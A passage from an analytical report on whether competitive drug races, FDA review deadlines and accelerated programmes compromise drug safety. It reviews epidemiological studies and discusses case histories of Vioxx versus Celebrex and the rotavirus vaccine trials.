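Lexchin found no statistically significant difference in how soon the two groups received their first warning (p = 0.08). Lexchin concluded from this that first-in-class drugs were as safe as the others and, because more of them were real therapeutic advances, had a better balance of benefit and harm. The claim of equal safety is too strong, because the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. The gap in the totals is 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 points in favour of first-in-class drugs to about 20 points against them.

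Part of the gap comes from differences in the diseases the drugs treat. More than a third of the first-in-class drugs were for cancer or the immune system, compared with under a fifth of the others, and these drugs receive more warnings whether or not they are first in class. Among drugs for other conditions, the gap is only 4 points.

Five of the first-in-class drugs (5.1 percent) and six of the others (3.1 percent) left the market. One of the five, drotrecogin alfa, left because it failed to show a benefit. Without it, the first-in-class share would be 4.1 percent, so this one debatable case accounts for half of the difference.

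### Two odds ratios from the same American drugs

Ikeda, Kaneko and Narukawa (2020), in *Post‐marketing safety‐related regulatory actions on first‐in‐class drugs*, studied 264 drugs that the FDA approved between 2003 and 2013. In a more detailed doctoral thesis, *Postmarketing Risk Evaluation of First-in-class Drugs in the U.S*, Ikeda counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and ordinary new label warnings. Of the drugs affected by these actions, nearly all received an ordinary warning, 35 received a boxed warning, and only two were withdrawn.

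The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of drugs that had it divided by the number that did not, and an odds ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

| Safety action after approval | First-in-class drugs (84) | Other new drugs (180) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 43 (51%) | 94 (52%) | 0.96 (0.57 to 1.61) |
| Specific to the drug | 36 (43%) | 48 (27%) | 2.06 (1.20 to 3.55) |

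An action is specific to a drug if it arose from reports or studies of that drug. For the lower row, Ikeda and colleagues excluded drugs whose only warnings were for allergies, liver injury or class effects. Class effects are harms the FDA attributes to a drug because of evidence from other drugs in its class. First-in-class drugs had a third of later drugs' odds of a class-effect warning. This offset their additional warnings based on harms to their own users, so the overall odds were almost equal.

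Suppose drugs A and B share a mechanism and damage the heart in the same proportion of patients. Drug A has been on sale longer, so the reports concern drug A, and the FDA then adds a warning to both labels. Each drug counts once in the upper row of the table, but only drug A counts in the lower row, even though drug B is just as dangerous.

The odds ratio of 0.96 therefore shows that the label of a first-in-class drug is no more likely to get worse after approval than a follower's. The figure of 2.06 shows that new evidence of harm is more likely to come from a drug's own users if the drug is first in class. We would expect this even if the first drug were no more harmful and its trials no worse, because it has no predecessors to reveal the dangers of its mechanism. Follower drugs have another advantage in both rows, because their labels can mention from the start any danger the first drug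 has already revealed, so it never counts as a new warning.

After adjustment for other characteristics of the drugs, the odds ratio for drug-specific actions was still 1.87. But Ikeda excluded liver injury because it is hard to connect to a drug's mechanism and rare enough for trials to miss. That exclusion is questionable if the aim is to judge the trials, because a larger trial has a better chance of catching this kind of harm. Liver injury was also the reason for 6 of the 22 Canadian withdrawals in Lexchin's earlier study.

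### Novelty by other measures

Mol and colleagues instead measured novelty by how much a drug improves on existing treatments. They found serious safety issues after approval in 25 percent of Europe's most important innovations and in 14 percent of non-innovative drugs. After adjustment, the important innovations had 1.76 times the rate, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 3.77, so the difference could be due to chance.

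Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, had more data because they counted reports of serious adverse events, covering 293 US drugs. After adjusting for sales and other factors, they estimated that a drug with a priority rating generated 57 more reports a year than one without, compared with an average of 60. They also describe Mary Olson's *Are novel drugs more risky for patients than less novel drugs?* (2004), which reached a similar conclusion about priority drugs. Olson's *The risk we bear* (2008) found the same for novel drugs.

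Doctors may be more likely to report problems with a drug that interests them. Grabowski and Wang raise this possibility, but if it explained the gap, one might expect the gap to narrow over a drug's first years on sale, and they found no significant narrowing. The FDA also knew about many of the dangers in advance. In Grabowski and Wang's data, 24 percent of priority drugs had a general boxed warning at launch, compared with 5 percent of standard ones. A high number of adverse events can therefore mean that regulators accepted a known risk in exchange for a large benefit, rather than that testing was inadequate.

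### Later drugs raced too

None of these comparisons separates the effect of racing from the effect of novelty. Most followers in recent drug classes were already in human trials when the first drug won approval, so their developers also had a close rival. If racing weakens the testing of every drug in a contested class by the same amount, comparing the first drug with later ones will show no effect.

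In a hypothetical example, a drug normally has a 2 percent risk of being withdrawn from the market. A new mechanism adds 1 percentage point, and a close race adds 2.

| | First drug in the class | Later drug |
|---|---|---|
| Close race | 5% | 4% |
| Long lead | 3% | 2% |

First drugs differ from later ones by 1 point, which is the effect of novelty. The effect of racing is larger, but it appears only in a comparison of close races with long leads. If the winner of a race tested less thoroughly than its rivals, the comparison of first and later drugs would include some of that effect, mixed with the effect of novelty.

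Lexchin's list of withdrawals includes rofecoxib, which reached the US market within months of a rival with the same mechanism, and cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that caused severe muscle damage and had several established competitors. Both count as not first-in-class, so the comparison treats them the same as late copies that were not racing a competitor.

### Comparing close races with long leads

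A better study would compare first-in-class drugs that had a close rival with those that led by several years. A close rival would be a drug with the same mechanism that was in phase III when the first drug's maker designed its pivotal trials. Since every drug compared would be first in its class, novelty could explain much less of any difference in safety. The researcher could then repeat the comparison with second drugs. Neither Lexchin nor Ikeda and colleagues recorded how close each drug's nearest rival was.

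The time between the first and second approvals is an easier measure of the lead, but a harmful first drug can lengthen that gap. Krieger found that companies were more than twice as likely to end a project after a similar drug for the same disease failed. If a first drug's side effects deter other companies from developing similar drugs, its class will later look uncontested, and long leads will seem more dangerous than they are. Measuring rivalry at the time companies design their trials avoids most of this problem.

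Other biases would make races look worse, since drugs in large, contested markets tend to have more users and more substitutes. A study would therefore need to count harms per user and compare drugs for similar diseases that had been on sale for the same length of time. It should also separate harms listed on the first label from those found later.

### How many drugs such a study would need

Suppose that 2 percent of drugs with a long lead are eventually withdrawn and that a close race doubles the rate to 4 percent. The number of drugs needed in each group is roughly

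n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two withdrawal rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,137

If withdrawal rates were 2 and 4 percent, a study of Lexchin's size would have at best a one in seven chance of detecting the difference. A study that could detect it reliably would need about 2,270 drugs in total. Ikeda and colleagues found 84 first-in-class drugs in 11 years of US approvals, and at that pace it would take almost 300 years to collect enough first-in-class drugs.

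More common outcomes need far fewer drugs. The starting rates for warnings in this table are close to those in the American and Canadian studies:

| Outcome | Long lead | Close race | Drugs needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 2% | 4% | 2,270 |
| New boxed warning | 13% | 26% | 280 |
| Any serious warning | 25% | 50% | 110 |
| Any serious warning | 25% | 35% | 650 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume groups of equal size and no adjustment for disease, sales or time on the market. A doubling of serious warnings would be a very large effect, so the last row is probably a more realistic target than the one above it. Researchers could reach it only by combining several decades of approvals or including later drugs, and the result would still depend on how regulators decide when to issue a warning.

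### Drugs that companies were reluctant to drop

Adverse event reports far outnumber withdrawals and warnings, so they can reveal smaller differences. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) uses them to study another kind of pressure. Companies should judge a project by its prospects, but executives may be reluctant to stop one they have already put a lot of time into.

Guenzel and Liu studied trials that ran late because the hospitals and clinics involved had become busier with other trials. Companies could learn little about the drug from such delays, yet the delays made them more likely to continue to the next phase. On average, companies stopped 31 percent of projects instead of continuing. A delay one standard deviation longer was associated with a stopping rate about 4 percentage points lower. The effect was about twice as strong when the chief executive in charge at the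 start of the trial was still there at the end.

If companies push forward drugs they would otherwise have dropped, the ones that reach the market may be less safe. Guenzel and Liu estimate that each extra month of delay raised adverse events by about 1 percent, both one year and three years after launch, though neither estimate was statistically significant. They call the increase modest, but the average trial phase finished nearly a year late, which would imply about 12 percent more adverse events if the estimate were accurate. The result is too uncertain to show either that patients were harmed or that the FDA filtered out the weaker drugs. Some patients may also have benefited, because a six-month delay raised a rare-disease drug's chance of reaching the market by 1.5 percentage points, from just over 10 percent.

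This pressure comes from a company's own past decisions and affects projects that are running late, so it differs from a race. But the same method could be used to study rivalry. A researcher could replace the unexpected delay with a rival's unexpected gain, such as a breakthrough designation, and then count adverse events per user for the competing drugs that still reached the market.

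## Review deadlines, faster programmes and drug safety

Regulators can also be rushed by legal deadlines, holidays and political demands, and researchers have studied what happened to the drugs they approved under this pressure. These studies test whether haste harms safety, but not whether rivalry causes haste, because the FDA has no competitor in approving drugs for the US market.

A hurried company may never collect the data that would reveal a safety problem, whereas a hurried reviewer may misjudge data the company has already collected, since the main trials are finished when the review begins. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, point out that the reviewer might approve a drug that deserved rejection, approve an unsafe dose, or overlook a dangerous interaction with another drug.

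### The user-fee law of 1992

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. That year, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more staff. In return, the FDA has to decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline, which is six months for priority drugs. For standard drugs, the deadline was 12 months until Congress shortened it to 10 in 1997.

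In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain that the FDA stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed these targets. Once a drug was late, it no longer counted towards the target, so reviewers had less reason to hurry. The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, so the law does not oblige it to approve anything.

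The average approval time fell from 34 months to 16, according to PNHP, a US doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. The group also describes a study in which 26.7 percent of drugs approved after the law later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 percent of earlier drugs. But *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* reports no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings before and after the law.

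Comparing the two periods is a weak test of the effect of haste. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so a shorter review did not necessarily mean less work on each drug. Better monitoring would make the newer drugs look more dangerous than the older ones. But half of all boxed warnings came more than 12 years after a drug went on sale, so many of the newer drugs' harms may not have emerged yet.

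### Approvals just before the deadline

A better test compares drugs that the FDA reviewed under the same law but approved at different points in the review. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn made this comparison in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008). They reported that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines and that these drugs later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the result, and Carpenter published a longer study with other colleagues in 2012.

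The first part of the 2012 study covers 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, Carpenter and colleagues estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. The table compares standard drugs with similar drugs reviewed before the law, at the same point in their review. A figure of 1 would mean no change.

| Deadline for standard drugs | Approval in month 10 | Approval in month 12 |
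|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.4 times as likely | 11.7 times as likely |
| 10 months | 7.8 times as likely | 3.8 times as likely |

The peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress moved the deadline, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak. The pattern is less clear for priority drugs. In the sixth month, when their deadline falls, approval was about 17 times as likely as before the law, but it was still 11 times as likely in the seventh.

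In the second part, Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease, the company's experience and the year of the application.

| Event after approval | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
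|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Maker stops selling a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before the deadline also had about 70 percent more safety alerts. The estimate for withdrawals is very imprecise because regulators and companies withdraw so few drugs.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when FDA staff agree the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, some FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved just before the deadline may have been even less likely to go before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

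An alternative explanation is that worrying drugs take longer to review. Reviewers might approve a clearly safe drug in month seven and argue about a doubtful one until the deadline. The late approvals would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues compared the last-minute approvals with drugs approved before the law at a similar point in their review, and report that the results held. The check is useful, but the two groups come from different decades.

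### The FDA's reply

*Time Enough for Safety*, by the FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, rejects the 2012 findings. It argues that the study's data contained several clear errors and that its analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When the researchers used corrected data and added such variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

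The same three researchers and two others then did their own study using an internal FDA database. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) followed 219 drugs that companies submitted from November 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 30 of them had received a new boxed warning and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. Neither the timing of approval relative to the deadline nor the number of patients in the trials predicted these events.

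But 219 drugs are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Suppose the FDA approved 90 of them close to the deadline and 17 of those later received a boxed warning, compared with 13 of the other 129. The odds of a warning would be twice as high near the deadline, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from just under 1 to about 4.5, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

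Drugs with priority review were about 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later boxed warning. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports that the researchers point to the greater risk regulators accept in drugs for serious illnesses, rather than to the shorter review. Drugs that already carried a boxed warning at approval were nearly four times as likely to receive another, often for an unrelated danger.

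Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) reached a result closer to Carpenter's in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved near the deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, which included withdrawals, boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. But drugs that spent less than 200 days in review had under half the rate of the others, probably because reviewers can finish quickly when the evidence is clear. This makes it more plausible that difficult drugs account for some of the excess near the deadline.

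The FDA researchers had better records than Carpenter, but their employer had an interest in showing that its deadlines did no harm. Deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA approvals and probably made some decisions worse, though Downing's estimate of a near doubling is more believable than a sevenfold rise in withdrawals.

### December, month-ends and holidays

Countries set different legal deadlines for drug review, but their calendar years all end in December. Cohen and colleagues studied 3,312 US drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014.

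| | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year's approvals in December | 15.1% | 21.1% |
| Average share in each other month | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Extra approvals in the last third of a month | 46% | 51% |

Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a break. Legal deadlines do not explain these surges, because the deadlines run from the date of each application and differ in length between countries. Annual targets do not explain them either, at least in the United States, where the FDA counts its approvals by a financial year that ends in September.

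In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The gap was wider in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, December drugs had about 10 percent more reports.

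Cohen and colleagues tested whether regulators simply leave difficult drugs until the end of the year. They found that drugs approved in December were no more likely than others to have an unusual chemical structure or a new biological target. In the US data, the effect remained after adjusting for priority status and the number of prescriptions. December drugs may still have been harder to judge in ways these measures do not capture.

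Cohen and colleagues found no surge in applications timed for a December decision, which might have suggested that companies were saving their riskiest applications for that busy month. Companies would have to submit these applications in February for a standard review or in June for a priority review. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more reports of harm than other drugs, so the excess was limited to drugs actually approved that month.

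Some of the other results are hard to believe. In the United States, drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had about 2.4 times as many reports of adverse effects, which seems far too large for one hurried week. Drugs that the FDA approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about two thirds more reports of serious harm, a statistically significant difference even though the FDA has no reason to rush then. A likely cause is that a drug for several diseases appears several times in the data. The calculations allow for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for this repetition, so a few drugs with many reports could make chance differences look significant.

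Cohen and colleagues also estimate how many people die because of rushed reviews in the United States and Europe. Regulators there approve about 77 drugs each December, and other drugs have about 1,200 reports each. An extra 20 percent for the December drugs comes to roughly 18,500 reports, of which about 7.6 percent involve a death. That gives 1,400 deaths for each year's December approvals, and other assumptions raise the figure to as many as 9,000. These numbers are very rough, because a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the death. They also leave out any patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

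The proposed remedies would at least require few resources. Regulators could limit approvals in any month to twice the recent average, or wait until January and then review again the drugs they had approved just before the holidays.

### Faster development with the FDA's help

The breakthrough therapy designation, which also affects what rivals do, speeds up the trials rather than the review. Senior FDA staff advise the company on which patients to enrol, what to measure and whether the trial needs a comparison group. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

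A simple comparison between these drugs and others would be misleading, partly because these are more often cancer drugs and have more adverse event reports per user on average. Chandra and colleagues therefore looked for similar drugs from before the programme began in 2012. They started with 60 breakthrough drugs and found 23 earlier ones that would probably have qualified. They matched the drugs on type of molecule, disease area, any boxed warning at approval, participation in other FDA programmes and whether the company was publicly listed.

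Drug development was also changing for other reasons, so the study matched 167 newer drugs without the designation to 109 earlier ones in the same way and used difference-in-differences to remove the general trend.

By this measure, the designation shortened the time from the start of phase III to the application by 23 percent, or about a year. Inexperienced companies gained the most in phase III, which suggests the advice mattered. As a check, Chandra and colleagues looked at drugs with Fast Track status, an older FDA designation without the same intensive advice. Those drugs did not reach the application any sooner after 2012.

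The trials of breakthrough drugs were simpler but no smaller. Phase III trials of these drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to be randomised and 45 points less likely to be double-blind. Kao estimated that these likelihoods fell by only 1.5 and 2.5 points in trials that began after a rival's approval. The two studies cover different kinds of drugs and trials, but the regulator's advice seems to have changed trial design far more than a competitor's success did.

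Chandra and colleagues defend the simpler trials by arguing that patients join more readily if they know they will get the new drug. In some late-stage cancers, tumours almost never shrink without treatment, so a drug's effect can be clear without a comparison group. That argument works better for benefits than for harms. For example, the signs of earlier deaths with PI3K inhibitors for blood cancer came from randomised trials.

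Reports of adverse events per user were no higher for breakthrough drugs, and Chandra and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than about 20 percent. But they counted reports only in the first two to six months after approval, because doctors may later use a drug for other diseases, which would confuse the comparison. That period is too short to reveal most late harms. Mooghali and colleagues studied cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 69 percent of which had the breakthrough designation. For the drugs in their study, the first safety action typically came more than two years after approval.

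The matching may also have missed the most important difference between the groups, because the FDA bases the designation on early results, which were not among the characteristics used to find similar drugs. A shorter and simpler trial can be enough to show that a very effective drug works, so part of the 23 percent may reflect better drugs rather than better advice. The comparison also depends on only 23 earlier drugs. One of the researchers, Kathleen Miller, works at the FDA and also took part in the 2017 study that found no effect of deadlines.

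Chandra and colleagues suggest that studies after approval can fill gaps left by a simple phase III trial. This works only if harms come to light quickly. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to demand such studies and change labels, but AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs, approved over nearly two decades, which found that the law did not change the overall time to the first safety action, although some kinds of action came sooner. Monitoring may still have improved, because better monitoring finds some harms earlier but also finds late ones that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which raises the average. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that monitoring will make up for weaker trials.

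### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a programme that aimed to review drugs in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. It was for drugs that served national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. Unlike the vouchers for neglected tropical diseases, these could not be sold. A panel of specialists discussed each application with senior officials, and the usual legal standards for approval still applied.

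McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that 12 of the 22 drugs that received vouchers had won approval by November 2026. Several arrived at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. They included obesity drugs from two competitors, Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly. An eight-month lead is valuable in a close race, so a programme like this can affect which company wins as well as how carefully the FDA reviews each drug.

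RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Critics also worried that companies received favourable treatment for meeting President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA awarded the vouchers.

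The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left the agency in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the US health department says it is continuing. McGovern reports that the FDA's career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

It is too early to know whether these reviews missed anything, and 12 drugs may never be enough to find out. If a quarter of comparable drugs eventually receive a serious warning, researchers would need to see about seven warnings among the 12 to be reasonably sure that the excess was not due to chance. Even if the very short review doubled the share to half, they would have only a 39 percent chance of seeing that many. Some of the approvals are also less informative than others. One, for example, was for a higher dose of semaglutide, which many people already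 take.

### Which kinds of speed look harmful

The best evidence of harm concerns decisions that regulators rush to make before a particular date. Carpenter's, Cohen's and Downing's studies all suggest such harm, although none fully rules out the possibility that the drugs were harder to judge. A short review does not seem dangerous in itself. The FDA can finish early because it has more staff or because the evidence is clear, and neither reason should make patients less safe. Even a well-staffed agency may need some minimum time to examine an application properly, and one or two months may be too short, but nobody has yet measured this.

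Faster development is harder to judge. The breakthrough programme shortened development by about a year without reducing the number of patients in trials and with no early sign of extra harm. But it saved that time partly by giving up randomisation and blinding, so the FDA probably knew less about each drug when it approved it. That trade-off may be worthwhile for patients who have no other treatment, but it would be less so for a follow-on drug, because patients could take the first drug in its class while they waited for a better trial.

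A company in a race could also save time by enrolling fewer patients or following them for less time, which would be more damaging. The deadline and holiday studies cover drugs whose trials were already complete, and the breakthrough programme did not change the size of trials. Their mild results therefore offer little reassurance about a company that skips part of the testing.

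## Four drug races in detail

Case histories can show how people inside a company reacted to a rival or to a worrying result, but not how often such reactions occur. Two of these four races harmed patients and two mostly went well. The races with good outcomes were chosen deliberately, so the split does not show how races usually end.

### Vioxx against Celebrex

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers. In the 1990s, several companies looked for a drug that would block only COX-2. Searle's Celebrex, which Pfizer helped to sell, won US approval at the end of December 1998, and Merck's Vioxx (rofecoxib) followed in May 1999. Patients could already get cheap pain relief, so the main reason to pay for either drug was that it might be gentler on the stomach.

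The trials that the FDA reviewed, in which about 5,000 people took Vioxx, showed no increase in heart attacks, but they were poorly suited to finding one. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* reports that their design gave patients with heart, circulatory or kidney disease little chance to take the drug. In Western Australia in 2000, 69 percent of people aged 65 and over who took arthritis medicines also took medicines for cardiovascular disease.

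Before Vioxx was approved, Merck's scientists had worried about its effect on the heart. In 1997 emails that the Wall Street Journal published in 2004, they discussed a trial to compare Vioxx's effect on the stomach with that of an older painkiller. Letting patients take aspirin, which protects the heart but irritates the stomach, would shrink Vioxx's advantage for the stomach, but forbidding it might result in more heart attacks in the Vioxx group. One scientist suggested leaving out patients at high risk of heart disease so that any difference between the groups would not be evident. Merck's lawyers said the emails had been taken out of context.

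VIGOR, the stomach trial that Merck eventually ran, was the first to reveal the danger. It compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* reports that 0.5 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. Competition probably helped to reveal the problem, because Merck would have had less reason to pay for such a large trial without its rivals.

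VIGOR had no placebo group, and its investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. This explanation was possible, but it was also the most convenient one for Merck. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks to explain the whole difference between the two groups, and aspirin prevents far fewer. But there were few heart attacks in the trial, so chance may have exaggerated the difference.

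### How the companies reported their results

Kao, citing a 2005 newspaper report, writes that Merck held back trial findings because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Celebrex. This is the most direct link between the rivalry and the handling of safety data. But Merck did send the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, and the investigators published them that November. The published paper left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Merck defended the omission by saying that they had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.

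Another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, also compared Vioxx with naproxen. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published results omitted some of the deaths. Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of the trial paper, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had written the first draft of the paper before asking for his help. The same review describes a study that used Merck's documents from the lawsuits and found that the company had manipulated data to play down the risks.

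Celebrex's makers also reported selectively, publishing the first six months of data from two trials, in which Celebrex appeared to cause fewer ulcers than older painkillers. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* calls these data misleading, and the longer-term results did not show a clear advantage. Each company therefore had a rival whose claims looked better than the evidence justified, so being candid would have put it at a greater disadvantage.

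The FDA did little to change this. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the agency to demand further safety tests, but it asked only for changes to the label. The new warning appeared in April 2002, nearly two years after the FDA received VIGOR. The agency had to negotiate label changes with the company because it could not order them until Congress gave it that power in 2007.

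### The withdrawal of Vioxx and Merck's defence

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. In this trial, called APPROVe, patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than patients taking a placebo after 18 months of treatment. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison group took a placebo instead. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

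Estimates of the harm vary widely. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure comes from multiplying 80 million users by APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. It is almost certainly too high, because patients in the trial took Vioxx daily for up to three years, while many other users took it for only a few weeks. For the United States, the two reviews that criticise the companies' reporting both give roughly 100,000 extra events, but one cites about 10,000 deaths and the other 40,000 to 60,000.

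In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006), writing for Merck, called any suggestion of improper conduct false. He argued that Vioxx had helped patients who often had no other medicine that worked, and that Merck's marketing had described the risks accurately. Kravitz, the doctor whose article had prompted the letter, replied in *Author's Reply* (2006) that he had not accused Merck of misconduct. He had argued that more evidence should have come before mass marketing, and had suggested a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to the public. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits, without admitting fault.

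A company with no competitors would also want to protect a drug that earned $2.5 billion a year. Rivalry is easier to see in how the companies presented their results than in the size of the trials before approval. The 1997 emails show a commercial motive for keeping certain patients out of a trial, but Merck's staff were worried about the comparison with older painkillers, not with Celebrex.

### A vaccine race after a safety withdrawal

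Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Wyeth's vaccine against it, RotaShield, reached the US market in 1998. Wyeth withdrew it in October 1999 after monitoring linked it to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The rate was about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Merck's RotaTeq was in phase II trials at the time, and GSK was developing Rotarix. Wyeth's exit left the two companies competing for a market with no established product.

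Both companies then ran safety trials of more than 60,000 infants. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, explain how Merck chose the size of its trial. Researchers watched for intussusception for at least 42 days after every dose. In planning the trial's size, they cautiously counted only 30 days after each of the first two doses, which made 102 days in total. Without any vaccine, they expected about 50 cases per 100,000 infants in a year. The expected number of cases in a trial of 60,000 infants was therefore

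60,000 × (102/365) × (50/100,000) ≈ 8

| Infants in the trial, half of them vaccinated | Cases expected without any effect of the vaccine | Extra cases at RotaShield's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 60,000 | 8.4 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 5 |

Most vaccine trials before approval involve 5,000 to 10,000 people. In a trial that size, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield would most likely cause no extra cases, and a single case would look like chance.

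Even a trial of 60,000 infants could not prove that RotaTeq was safe, so Merck aimed to show with 95 percent confidence that the vaccine did not multiply the risk by more than ten. This target was stricter than it sounds because, with only eight cases, the trial could meet it only if no more than four were in vaccinated infants. An independent board also checked the balance after every confirmed case and could recommend stopping the trial. Heyse and colleagues estimated that a safe vaccine had a 6 percent chance of triggering a stop, while one that multiplied the risk by six or more would almost certainly trigger one.

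They also calculated that a trial of this design would have had at least an 85 percent chance of detecting RotaShield's risk. This may be optimistic. If RotaShield caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, the 30,000 vaccinated infants would have had only about three extra cases on average, so the result would have depended heavily on luck.

The FDA's outside advisers unanimously approved Merck's plan in May 2000. The trial began in January 2001 and lasted four years, at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. It had not met its target after enrolling 60,000 infants, so Merck enrolled another 10,000. Merck was under pressure to launch, but it kept to a rule it had agreed to in advance, even though the rule could delay the launch. Three of the four people who describe the trial worked for Merck, but the design was public before the results were known.

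### What the large trials could and could not find

In Merck's trial, six vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose. In GSK's trial of about 63,000 infants, six vaccinated infants and seven in the placebo group developed it within 31 days. Merck's RotaTeq won US approval in 2006. GSK's Rotarix won US approval in 2008, after GSK had already launched it in Mexico.

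Later monitoring in several countries found that both vaccines carry a small risk of intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* puts it at about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, well below RotaShield's risk. Even *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants*, which pooled 25 trials with 200,594 participants, found only 11 cases in the vaccine groups and 9 in the placebo groups within 31 days.

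Suppose a vaccine causes three extra cases per 100,000 infants, all in the week after the first dose, when about one case would happen anyway. With the formula used earlier for drug withdrawals, a trial would need

n = 7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.00004) / 0.00003² ≈ 436,000

infants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No company is likely to run a trial of 870,000 infants before selling a vaccine. Monitoring after approval has to find risks this small, however careful the developer is.

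The large trials may also have done harm by delaying vaccination. Rotavirus was killing roughly half a million children a year around 2000, mostly in poor countries, where a vaccine with RotaShield's risk would have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the new vaccines were still in development, and poor countries might not have been able to buy them quickly anyway.

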